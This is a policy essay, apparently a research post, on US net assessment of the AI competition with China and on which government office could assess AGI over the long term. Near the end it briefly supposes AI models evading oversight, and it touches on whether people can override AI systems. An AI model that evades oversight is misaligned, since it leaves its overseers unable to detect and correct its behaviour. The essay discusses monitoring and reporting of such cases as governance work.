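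Wohlstetter's comparison of official forecasts with later Soviet deployments showed that the forecasts were usually too low. In his second article, he wrote that the theory of regular overestimation had developed while these underestimates were accumulating. He also thought that Soviet forces were expanding while American ones were losing ground. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* quotes him as writing that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions." Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 that the two countries were like apes on a treadmill, and that Washington should try restraint and see whether Moscow followed.

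Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, took a position between them. He agreed that the term "arms race" misled people as much as it informed them, but he did not think it unreasonable to believe in one. Each country had named the other as its main adversary and was "almost desperately attentive" to its weapons programs.

Wohlstetter's question is worth asking about AI, because the United States and China may be racing in some respects and not in others. But his evidence is about how many missiles the Soviets built, so it does not show that Washington never overreacted.

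Denying that there was a race did not have a calming effect either. Wohlstetter's articles helped prompt the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts challenged the CIA's estimates and exaggerated several Soviet programs. Hawks used Team B's report to argue for a larger buildup.

Even so, his work supports the main defense of net assessment, that a careful comparison can contradict the belief that there is a race. An assessor who noticed Beijing turning away Nvidia's chips would have had reason to doubt Helberg. Frelinger and Mueller studied the same rivalry as the commission and recommended resilience rather than trying to win.

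An assessment can also show that a country's own haste is a weakness. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that frontier AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. If American developers improve their models faster than their security, China may be able to steal the results of their expensive research. An assessment should count this as an American weakness, which would give officials a competitive reason to slow down.

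### Separating the method from politics and commerce

An accurate assessment may not stop a race that has already begun. The Manhattan Project started because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but most of his colleagues carried on.

In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap," saying that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, while the United States had dozens. The Kennedy administration still continued a buildup that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If fear of being behind had been the main cause, the plans should have shrunk once the fear proved groundless. Campaign promises and the Air Force's ambitions probably explain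 more of the buildup.

Four months after Hegseth closed ONA, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, so officials evidently did not need the office to think of AI as a race. But this is weak evidence that net assessment has no influence, because people Marshall trained had spent decades spreading his ideas through the government and think tanks.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign officials to two groups and give both the same facts, organized for one group around who is ahead and for the other around what could go wrong for both countries. Each official would then choose between releasing a model early and testing it for longer. If half of one group and 30 percent of the other chose early release, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That total of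 about 180 is more than the number who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. RAND could also vary the briefing in its Day After AGI exercises, though six runs would be far too few. Both approaches would test the effect of presentation alone, but they wouldn't show how officials behave under real pressure.

An assessor could measure the effect of commerce by comparing how developers respond to Chinese and American rivals. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, so a Chinese model can speed up an American company without the Pentagon's involvement. The assessor could record how long outside testers get with each new model and see whether that time falls more after a Chinese launch or an American one. If it falls just as much after an American launch, changing how the Pentagon writes about China would do little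 to slow the companies down.

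## The 2021 call for a technology net assessment and what followed

In March 2021 a federal commission proposed that the White House compare American technology with that of rival countries every year. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, who later helped write the MAIM proposal, chaired the commission. The other 14 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). These executives knew the industry well, but their companies also sold computing services to the government and stood to gain if it spent more on AI.

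The commission first asked the Pentagon to act. Its July 2020 memo called for a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, with a plan for pursuing disruptive technologies (NSCAI, 2020). In its final report, the commission gave the main role to the White House.

### What the commission asked for

The proposal is in chapter 9, and the detail is in a draft executive order that the commission wrote, printed in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021). The order does not use the words "net assessment". It would have set up a Technology Competitiveness Council and required it to give the president a National Technology Strategy within a year and every year after that. The call for a technology net assessment amounts to one of the strategy's nine required elements, an analysis of technology trends together with an "assessment of the relative competitiveness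 of U.S. technology sectors" against strategic competitors.

The vice president would have chaired the council, and a new assistant to the president would have run its staff. Its members would have been sixteen named officials, including the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council could have asked government agencies for any data it needed, but it would have had no power to demand data from companies. An advisory committee of up to 16 presidential appointees, some from outside government, could have filled part of that gap, though it would have expired after two years unless the president extended it. A separate NSCAI chapter, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, recommended that the intelligence agencies collect more scientific and technical intelligence and put one executive in charge of coordinating it.

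NSCAI's main complaint was about who had authority over technology policy. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office each handled part of it, which the commission said left the president and vice president to settle disagreements. The new council would provide a forum for settling them and align budgets with the strategy, using the comparison with China as one input.

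Marshall would probably have disliked the arrangement. Most of the other required elements were recommendations on issues such as export controls, research funding and talent, so the same document would have combined a diagnosis of the competition with policy prescriptions. The council also had to assess the government's efforts to stay ahead, which it would have coordinated itself. If its staff had found that export controls were helping Chinese chipmakers, the finding would have had to get past the commerce secretary, who enforces the controls and had a seat on the council.

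The commission could have replied that a diagnosis is useless if nobody acts on it. The Defense Science Board warned in 1987 about dependence on foreign chips and in 2005 that chip production was moving abroad, but Congress did not pass a large program to bring factories back until 2022. On chips, at least, the government lacked decisions more than warnings, which favors the commission's design over a small office that only writes assessments. But such an office can tell a president that his policy is failing, which a council of the officials responsible for it is unlikely to do.

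### Comparing industries instead of armed forces

ONA had studied technology for decades, as its 1992 assessment shows. CNAS's *Mind the Gap* (2024) praises some of that work but argues that the office looked at technology mainly for its effect on the US military, and that technology competed with other subjects for the office's attention. The paper names semiconductors, 5G mobile networks and biotechnology as areas where Washington lacked long-term analysis.

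A military assessor studying chips wants to know whether an enemy could cut off the supply for American missiles. A technology assessor also asks which country trains the engineers, who can finance a new factory and which foreign customers will come to depend on the rival's products. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, calls this broader analysis "science and technology net assessment." He wants universities, companies and federally funded research centers to contribute, and he recommends starting with a pilot program on current competitions.

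Information about technology is easier to get than information about Soviet logistics was, since companies publish accounts and researchers publish papers. The comparison is harder, because ONA could judge the military balance in Europe by imagining a war there, whereas no single contest would show which country was ahead in biotechnology. It is also unclear which country some strengths belong to. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them using Dutch machines. Counting those chips as American assets means assuming that Taiwan will still be able to supply them.

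CSIS's *Tech Edge* criticizes comparisons that add up patents, models or market shares at one moment, and looks instead for what lets a country keep producing them. Marshall made a similar objection to counting divisions. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a group of academics who tried out methods for the National Science Foundation, found no mature field of technology assessment to draw on. RAND's *Net Technical Assessment* describes a method the Pentagon had meanwhile paid for, but because the department's research and engineering side sponsored it, the work did not give the White House an assessor.

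### The bills of 2022 and 2023

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the think tank SCSP to continue its work. SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) proposed a process for government and industry to make technology strategy together, and a permanent organization to run it. SCSP argued that the United States had almost missed the importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government was responsible for spotting such technologies. It also wanted a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center to collect economic, financial and technological intelligence for policymakers.

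President Biden did not create the council. Senators Michael Bennet and Mark Warner, both Democrats, and Ben Sasse, a Republican, proposed an office with a narrower job in the U.S. Senate's *American Technology Leadership Act of 2022* (2022). It would compare American technology with other countries' and leave strategy to others. In a one-page summary, *The American Technology Leadership Act*, the senators argued that the Pentagon compared American tanks and aircraft with other countries', but nobody did the same for AI or quantum computing. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Sasse left the Senate the same month, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, replaced him as a sponsor.

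Bennet, Young and Warner introduced the second version on 8 June 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023) would have the president establish an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which an outside research center or group of centers would help under an agreement. The office would compare the United States with other countries in research, education, manufacturing, finance and the technical workforce. It would also study how fast technologies were changing and where the United States or other countries depended on a rival's products. The president's science, economic and national security advisers would jointly set its priorities.

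The office had a stronger claim to government data than ONA did. It could ask any executive agency in writing for whatever it judged necessary, subject to the law and to the protection of sensitive intelligence sources. It could get data from companies only by inviting contributions or buying what was for sale. MeriTalk reported that Bennet thought a full assessment needed both classified and commercial information.

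| | ONA | Technology Competitiveness Council, 2021 | Office of Global Competition Analysis, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Armed forces and what sustains them | Technology sectors | Research, workforce, finance and production |
| Who writes | A small Pentagon staff and its contractors | A White House staff | Government staff and an outside research center |
| Main reader | Secretary of defense | President | White House and federal agencies |
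| Data | Secret and open; services often reluctant | Agencies, on request | Agencies, on written request; commercial data |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every year | Short- and long-term studies, no fixed schedule |
| Recommends policy | No | Yes | Supports policymaking, with no duty to recommend |

Of the two proposals, the 2023 office was closer to Marshall's idea of an assessor, but it had weaknesses that ONA did not. Bracken advised assessors to look for important questions that nobody was working on, but three busy officials would have had to agree on the office's questions first. Congress would have received a yearly report on the office's activities, priorities and borrowed staff, but the bill did not entitle members to the findings. Unclassified versions of the findings were to go to federal agencies where practicable.

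The bill authorized $20 million for the first year. If an analyst costs $400,000 a year with overhead, which is a guess, the money would pay for about 50 analysts to cover every technology important to security or prosperity. The Pentagon later agreed to spend up to ten times as much on Anthropic's models.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and it does not appear to have gone any further. Bennet and Young were still advocating for it in January 2024, according to Government Executive's *Senate duo advocates for a new federal office* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended a year later. The sponsors have not publicly explained why it stalled. Cost is an unlikely reason, and since most bills never leave committee, the failure is poor evidence that senators disliked the idea. The bill may have stalled because there was no larger bill to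 attach it to. The Washington Times (2023) noted that it was introduced a month after Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called for a second package of laws on competition with China, and that package never passed.

Congress enacted part of Schumer's first effort in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip factories and authorizes more research. The act also required some national strategies on science and technology, which the 2023 bill directed the new office's overseers to consider. It created a technology directorate at the National Science Foundation with a duty to help identify the country's challenges and the technologies that could meet them. The academics' network was meant to support that duty. One of its endorsers, William Bonvillian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's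 final report that the country had been "flying blind" about its competitors.

Congress enacted the proposals for the factories and the research directorate, but not those for the council and the competition office. The directorate is a poor substitute for either, because it mainly funds research and has no authority over the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. In the January 2025 memo that compared American and Chinese paths to AGI, SCSP was still asking for a small team of technology strategists, this time under the vice president.

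### How far the proposals would have helped with AGI

The commission's comparison included private industry, which Cold War balances had treated mostly as a supplier to the armed forces. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said of American technology firms that "They are not instruments of state power," which was a good starting point for an assessor. But it also said that even large technology companies could not be expected to match China's resources or make the investments the United States needed. Five years later, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, more than 13 times the size of China's largest state chip fund. By 2026 one American technology company was also strong enough to turn down the Pentagon's terms.

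The council would have compared "technology sectors," a comparison that counts a company's models as American whether or not the government may use them. The 2023 office could have done somewhat better, because its right to agency records would have let it read the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and report which uses they excluded and when they ended. But it could not have made companies describe unreleased models, and nobody asked it to estimate how long the government would need to compel or replace a company.

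The proposals offer little on AGI itself. No chapter title in NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions AGI or loss of control, and the draft order for the council mentions neither. The January draft describes some AI systems of the time as "narrow and brittle" and says that much of the difficulty lay in putting existing methods to use. This was a fair description in early 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The commission's concern about timing was that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Halfway through that decade, American models still lead at the frontier, though the commission had made its warning conditional on trends continuing.

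The yearly schedule would also have been a problem. If Biden had signed the order in April 2021, the first strategy would have been due by April 2022 and the second by April 2023, and ChatGPT was released between those dates. A year's gap would matter more at the pace of AI progress in 2026. The 2023 office had no such timetable, and because its duties included studying rates of change, it could have tracked AI's progress month by month if its overseers wished.

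The commission did consider AI that does not work as intended. It devoted one chapter to testing and reliability and another to autonomous weapons, and warned in its draft that hurrying would be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI. It also wanted talks with Beijing on military AI and escalation, though it acknowledged that China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade. But none of this was part of the comparison the council had to make. American officials had divided the work in much the same way during the Cold War.

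The 2023 bill is harder to excuse because the danger was already in the news. Nine days before the senators introduced it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The bill's text does not mention AI, although *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023) gave it as an example of the technologies the proposed office would study. The only opponents in the text are other countries, so an assessor who wanted to compare AI systems with the people overseeing them would have had to interpret the mandate broadly.

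In May 2024, Young and three other senators published a plan for AI legislation that asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was, and assess its risks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its crash program that November, before anyone in government had the job of answering the senators' questions.

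## Where the US government could place long-range AGI assessment

In December 2025, Congress assigned AGI to a Pentagon committee of senior officers and under secretaries, which will dissolve at the end of 2027. Assessing a long competition requires a more permanent body. The government could put the work in the restored ONA, the Pentagon's AI office, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies, the White House or an outside research center, though each would do only some parts of it well.

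### What the work requires

The assessor should not answer to people who buy AI or promote it. He should be able to keep his job after telling the defense secretary, for example, that excluding Anthropic had weakened the United States. He also needs a way to learn what American companies have built but not released, and classified intelligence on rivals, because public comparisons leave out secret programs. Some of his staff must understand machine learning well enough to judge a developer's test results for themselves.

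The office needs protection from the daily business of government, or urgent questions will crowd out long studies. An assessor can look 25 years ahead and still revise his findings every few months. Those findings should go to a senior official who can act on them.

The office also has to outlast the people who set it up. ONA worked under 17 defense secretaries, counting Donald Rumsfeld twice, before the 18th closed it. That suggests each secretary had about a 6 percent chance of closing it. Secretaries served three years on average, so an office that studied AGI for 25 years would face about eight. At that rate, its chance of avoiding closure would be (17/18)^8, or about 63 percent. One closure is far too little data to estimate a rate, and an office without ONA's reputation would probably do worse.

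The ratings in the table are judgments, not measurements.

| Candidate | Independence | Intelligence on rivals | Unreleased US models | Technical staff | Long horizon | Senior reader | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONA, as restored | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Unclear | Fair |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Harrigan's AGI initiative (proposed) | Poor | Good | Fair | Good on paper | Fair | Fair | Fair |
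| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Intelligence agencies | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| White House task force | Poor | Good | Fair | Unclear | Unclear | Good | Poor |
| RAND or a similar center | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |

Adding up the ratings in a row would be misleading, because excellent intelligence does not make up for having no one to read the assessments. All the candidates depend largely on what the companies choose to show them, so none rates well on access to unreleased models, and moving the work between offices will not solve that problem.

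### ONA after its closure

Hegseth closed ONA by memo on 13 March 2025. He moved its civilians to other jobs, sent its officers back to their services and cancelled its research contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. He also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that fit his priorities. A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, 2025).

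The closure saved little money. CNAS (2025) described an office of a dozen or so people with about $20 million a year for research, and said its often contrarian work had changed American strategy. Washington think tanks did some of that research under contract, so they have some interest in praising it. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, thought the office was wasting money, a complaint that is hard to answer because of the office's secrecy. Five weeks before the closure, he asked Hegseth about its net assessments since 2007 and ten years of its contracts.

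The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office and downgraded it. Its present place in the Pentagon is hard to establish. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), an official list current to August, still gives the director's post as abolished and names nobody after James Baker. (The administration also calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

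The downgrade may explain the gap. Marshall and Baker were "principal staff assistants," a rank that made them direct advisers to the secretary, and the list appears to drop officials who lose that rank. For example, it includes a head of the Pentagon's privacy office only until 16 October 2025, the day Hegseth took the rank away from that post. ONA may have a director whom the list leaves out. If so, he probably lacks the direct access to the secretary that Marshall relied on.

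ONA still has advantages that no other candidate can match. It has a method for studying long-term competitions, and it neither buys AI nor has to persuade anyone to use it. Its staff have long handled secret material about rivals. But a dozen strategists cannot evaluate a frontier model, and companies have little reason to show them one. The rebuilt office may also be less free to disagree with the Pentagon, whose January 2026 memo on AI would be contradicted by a finding that moving too fast is more dangerous than moving too slowly.

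### The committee Congress created

Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act, enacted on 18 December 2025, told Hegseth to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reprints the text. The committee has to:

- write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
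- analyze where AI and the technologies behind it are heading
- assess what rivals may do with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing it
- propose defenses against rivals' use of it.

The second and third duties resemble net assessment, and both cover several time horizons. The adoption strategy must also consider whether people could override an AI system, which bears on loss of control. But the section does not require the committee to compare the United States with its rivals. Most of the committee's other work is policy, so the same people would describe the competition and decide what the Pentagon should do about it.

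The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who in August were Stephen Feinberg and General Christopher Mahoney, lead the committee. The eleven other named members include the officials in charge of research, the budget and weapons purchases, but not the under secretary for policy, who is responsible for strategy. Hegseth can add members.

The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human abilities at any task. Under a definition that strict, the committee could honestly report that AGI was far away even while AI was already changing the military balance.

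Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues expect that its busy members may be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who would write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements. The committee only has to meet once every three months. If it had started on time and held a two-hour meeting each quarter, it would have met for about 14 hours in total before expiring.

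A committee like this can go months without meeting, as a similar Pentagon council did. According to Military Times (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials blamed other priorities. Section 1535 sets a minimum number of meetings for the new committee, but the Pentagon does not have to tell the public whether they take place. In March, Senator Banks asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed.

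The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. That could help outsiders check how the department defines AGI and which forecasts it relies on. The committee is not required to report again before it expires on 31 December 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues think AI could well have overtaken top human experts. Its members have the authority to act on an assessment, so they would be better placed to use one than to write it.

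### Harrigan's plan for the Pentagon's AI office

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered a fuller design in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative within the activities of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (CDAO). The initiative would have no expiry date.

A dedicated group of analysts would follow China's progress toward AGI and write classified assessments at least once a year. They would keep a database of Chinese military AI programs, including who runs each program and what supplies it depends on. They would also judge whether American export controls were working, which is unclear from the available figures.

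The initiative's staff would also read American developers' safety policies, define several levels of AGI and run war games about crises. They would then plan how the Pentagon would work with developers and data center operators in a crisis. Harrigan wanted them to study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project.

His staffing rules address a weakness of ONA. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend at least 90 days working at leading laboratories. They might learn more about unreleased models there than from any published report. But they could also become reluctant to criticize companies that might later hire them, and a company could decide what they saw.

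The design is only partly a net assessment. The wider initiative would analyze the competition itself, but the analysts would study rivals, which makes their work closer to an intelligence estimate. They would also recommend countermeasures and changes to export controls, so they would be judging policies they had helped to write.

The larger problem is that analysts in the CDAO would work for an organization that exists to get the armed forces to use more AI. In January 2026, Hegseth placed the CDAO and five other innovation organizations under one technology chief, Emil Michael (The Cipher Brief, *Can the Pentagon’s New Innovation System Deliver?*, 2026). Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth, announcing the changes, contrasted a "peacetime science fair" with the "wartime arms race" he said adversaries were running. A CDAO analyst who thought that labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk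 had hurt the United States would have to say so to Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the label.

The CDAO has also had trouble keeping people for work that might slow AI adoption. GAO reported on 14 October that the CDAO's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganizing. The office had earlier abolished its technology directorate during a drive to cut staff and spending, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

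At the same rate, an AGI group with 20 posts would have six people. But this division's posts may be vacant mainly because leaders who wanted speed did not make it a priority, rather than because specialists are impossible to find. That would be worse for an AGI assessor in the same office, because higher salaries would not fix it. Harrigan's amendment would at least require a yearly report to Congress on vacancies, turnover and pay.

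Filing the amendment did not put Harrigan's plan into law. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on, and both chambers must agree on the final act. It is unclear whether the 2027 act includes any of the plan.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a stronger candidate for long-range AGI assessment than its name suggests. It already measures part of the competition through its tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the center its present name in June 2025, he included the state of international AI competition among the subjects it would assess.

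The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff are used to measuring things carefully for people who disagree. It has working relationships with developers, which ONA lacks. But its tests cover what a model can do now, not how a Chinese general would use it or whether Beijing would accept a seven-month lag for another decade. Hurrying to test each new model may also leave the center little time to think about 2040.

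CAISI is only partly independent. It does not buy weapons or fight wars, but its parent, the Commerce Department, both promotes and restricts exports of American technology. After Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably worry that showing CAISI an alarming result would give the department a reason to send another. The department's power over exports could make companies less candid in what they voluntarily disclose.

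The government could compel companies to report instead. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, suggests using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to build a register of American computing power. President Biden used the same act in October 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring information is a much smaller step than forcing a company to supply a model, as Hegseth threatened to do under the act.

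### The intelligence agencies and the White House task force

American intelligence agencies know more than any other candidate about secret foreign programs, and no president is likely to close them all. They also brief the White House daily. But they leave American forces out of their estimates, and legal rules limit what they may collect about Americans, including American companies. They could therefore study DeepSeek closely but not OpenAI, which would leave out the American half of a net assessment.

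The 2026 defense act did not change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the AI duties that Congress gave the agencies, and none of them involves comparing the United States with China. The National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, and the agencies need common standards for testing the models they use.

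Long-range studies don't always survive in the intelligence agencies either. Every four years, the National Intelligence Council used to publish *Global Trends*, which looked about twenty years ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group that wrote it. Defense One reported that acting director Bill Pulte later cut staff in the director's office. The Senate then confirmed Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to replace him.

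Clayton also leads the newest candidate, the "Super Intelligence Force." Trump chose him to head it in early October, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Five days earlier, when six companies signed the White House Accord, Trump had said he would name someone to oversee it, so supervising the companies' promises is probably a large part of Clayton's job.

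The advantage of this arrangement is that one official can read the secret reports on China, ask the companies for information and speak to the president. Marshall had no such position in 1973, when he needed several departments' consent for one modest study. But the accord is voluntary, so the companies do not have to answer Clayton's questions, and he also has intelligence agencies to run. Because he leads the president's AI policy, he may find it awkward to report that it is failing. He would also be assessing companies whose cooperation his task force needs.

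A president can also abolish a task force as quickly as he created it. Whatever Clayton's group learns could be lost in January 2029 unless its records and staff move to a permanent office before then.

### RAND and other research centers

RAND runs several federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofits that do research for the government under long-term agreements, usually of up to five years at a time. Federal rules give them access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not get, in return for avoiding conflicts of interest. They can also pay specialists more than the civil service can.

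RAND has a head start on the subject, with its Day After AGI exercises and its papers on racing, resilience and sabotage. Its researchers disagree with one another in print, which is a good sign for an organization that would do assessments. ONA did much of its work through outside researchers.

But a research center cannot make officials read its work, and the officials who commission it can stop paying for it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support. According to CBS News, that support included work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, another federally funded center. RAND's AI research has also received money from donors who worry about advanced AI. A skeptical official could cite that funding to dismiss a warning, even if the research was sound.

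The same episode shows that a law requiring an office may do little to protect it. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) points out that Congress requires the Pentagon to have a weapons-testing office, and no major weapon can enter full production without that office's approval. Hegseth complied by keeping the office, but he removed about three-quarters of its civilian staff.

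### A new office or an old one

An office designed from scratch would differ from ONA. Half of its staff might be engineers, and its director would have a legal right to information from developers. Its analysts would start tracking access to each model and people's control over AI systems before anyone became attached to assessing a balance between two sides.

An old office might struggle to make this change. CNAS criticized ONA in *Mind the Gap* for seeing technology mainly in military terms, and that habit could persist under a new mandate. If ONA hired three machine-learning specialists but their managers still thought this way, it might only produce better assessments of military robots.

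Marsh warns of a similar problem in hiring. Government pay is low for AI specialists, and many of them will not join an agency where they would work under supervisors who know little about AI. Political tests for applicants would shrink the pool further and leave the office with people who already agreed. He recommends putting the best specialists in small teams with a wide remit, much like ONA under Marshall.

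New offices have different weaknesses, because nobody is required to give them data and few people will defend them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members. The office had its own law, a good reputation and a budget of about $22 million in its last years, but a new majority stopped funding it in 1995. It closed, although the law remained in force. The technology council that the federal AI commission proposed in 2021 was never created.

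ONA, by contrast, had allies who protected it. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen planned to move it to the National Defense University, where it would have lost its direct access to him, but Marshall's allies helped persuade him not to. It survived another threat during the 2013 budget cuts. Those allies could not prevent its closure in 2025, but the office was back within about seven months, and few newer offices would have returned that quickly.

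ONA has also changed its subject before, from Soviet tanks to precision weapons. But that change was smaller than a shift from weapons to private AI companies would be, and Marshall was there to insist on it.

Marsh prefers to give Congress more of the work. He proposes a small joint committee on AGI, with its own staff and a two-year term, which could hold hearings and subpoena company leaders. Subpoenas would provide the access that every executive branch option lacks. But two years is a short time for this subject, and members who question a chief executive in public are also addressing other audiences, such as voters. The committee would be better at obtaining information from companies than at interpreting it.

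On balance, adapting ONA seems better than creating a new office, mainly because a new office might not have ten years to build a reputation before AGI arrives. This depends on ONA once again having a senior official who reads its work. If ONA's director now reports to someone several levels below the secretary, most of the advantage is gone, and a new office at the White House would be the better choice.

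### Separating measurement from diagnosis

The work could be divided among three organizations. CAISI could measure what models can do, who has access to them and how quickly people notice when the models misbehave. ONA could combine those results with intelligence on China to assess how the US-China competition is going. A research center could run war games and check both organizations' reasoning.

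Testing models and making long-range assessments suit different people. A test of a new model may be out of date in weeks, while a judgment about how Beijing allocates its chips may hold for years. Companies that would hesitate to show a model to the Pentagon after what happened to Anthropic might still show it to testers elsewhere. Separating the two jobs also makes it harder to distort the results, because the people who interpret a measurement cannot quietly change it.

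The danger is that one office will not learn what the other knows. In Bracken's story about the 1950s, a few intelligence officers knew that Soviet bomber engines were unreliable, but RAND's analysts never heard about it. AI also advances quickly, so delays in sharing results can leave an assessment out of date. Suppose that testing takes one month, clearing the results for release to ONA takes two and the diagnosis takes three. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it will have grown 2.8-fold between the start of testing and the secretary reading the assessment. If clearing the results takes only a week, it will have grown 2.1-fold.

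Officials can reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand what CAISI must report. For example, CAISI might have to send ONA any test result above a set level, and any case in which a model evaded oversight, within a week. ONA should also be able to request specific tests. Otherwise CAISI will tend to test tasks with checkable answers, and ONA will have no better evidence to use. Each office could also lend two or three people to the other, so that they learn which questions their colleagues had overlooked.

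The Pentagon already has a team that could supply some of the measurements. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act created it to develop a common way of assessing the AI models the department uses. But the method is not due until June 2027, and assessments of the main systems not until January 2028. The assessment requirement also excludes systems still in research and those with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. CAISI is therefore the better choice for frontier models.

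Choosing who should receive the assessments is harder. Marshall wrote for the defense secretary, but the main decisions about AGI concern export controls, agreements with Beijing and the government's power over companies, and the defense secretary controls none of these alone. The national security adviser is better placed to coordinate the departments, and Marshall's first assessments went to Kissinger when he held that post. Sending each assessment to both officials would make it somewhat less candid, since each might use it against the other, but it would also give the office a second official to defend it.

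Congress could protect the arrangement more firmly than it protected the weapons testers. The same 2026 act bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber teams that support weapons tests unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. A similar clause for ONA could set a minimum staff and budget, specify who receives its assessments, and require a public explanation before anyone closed it. The clause could not make a secretary heed those assessments, but it would prevent him from closing the office with only a memo.

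The steering committee's January report will help members of Congress judge how urgent this is. If it compares the United States with its rivals, defines AGI and identifies what the Pentagon does not know about AI companies, the committee may deserve to become a permanent office. If it mostly describes plans for buying more AI, Congress will have good reason to give the work to someone else before the committee expires.
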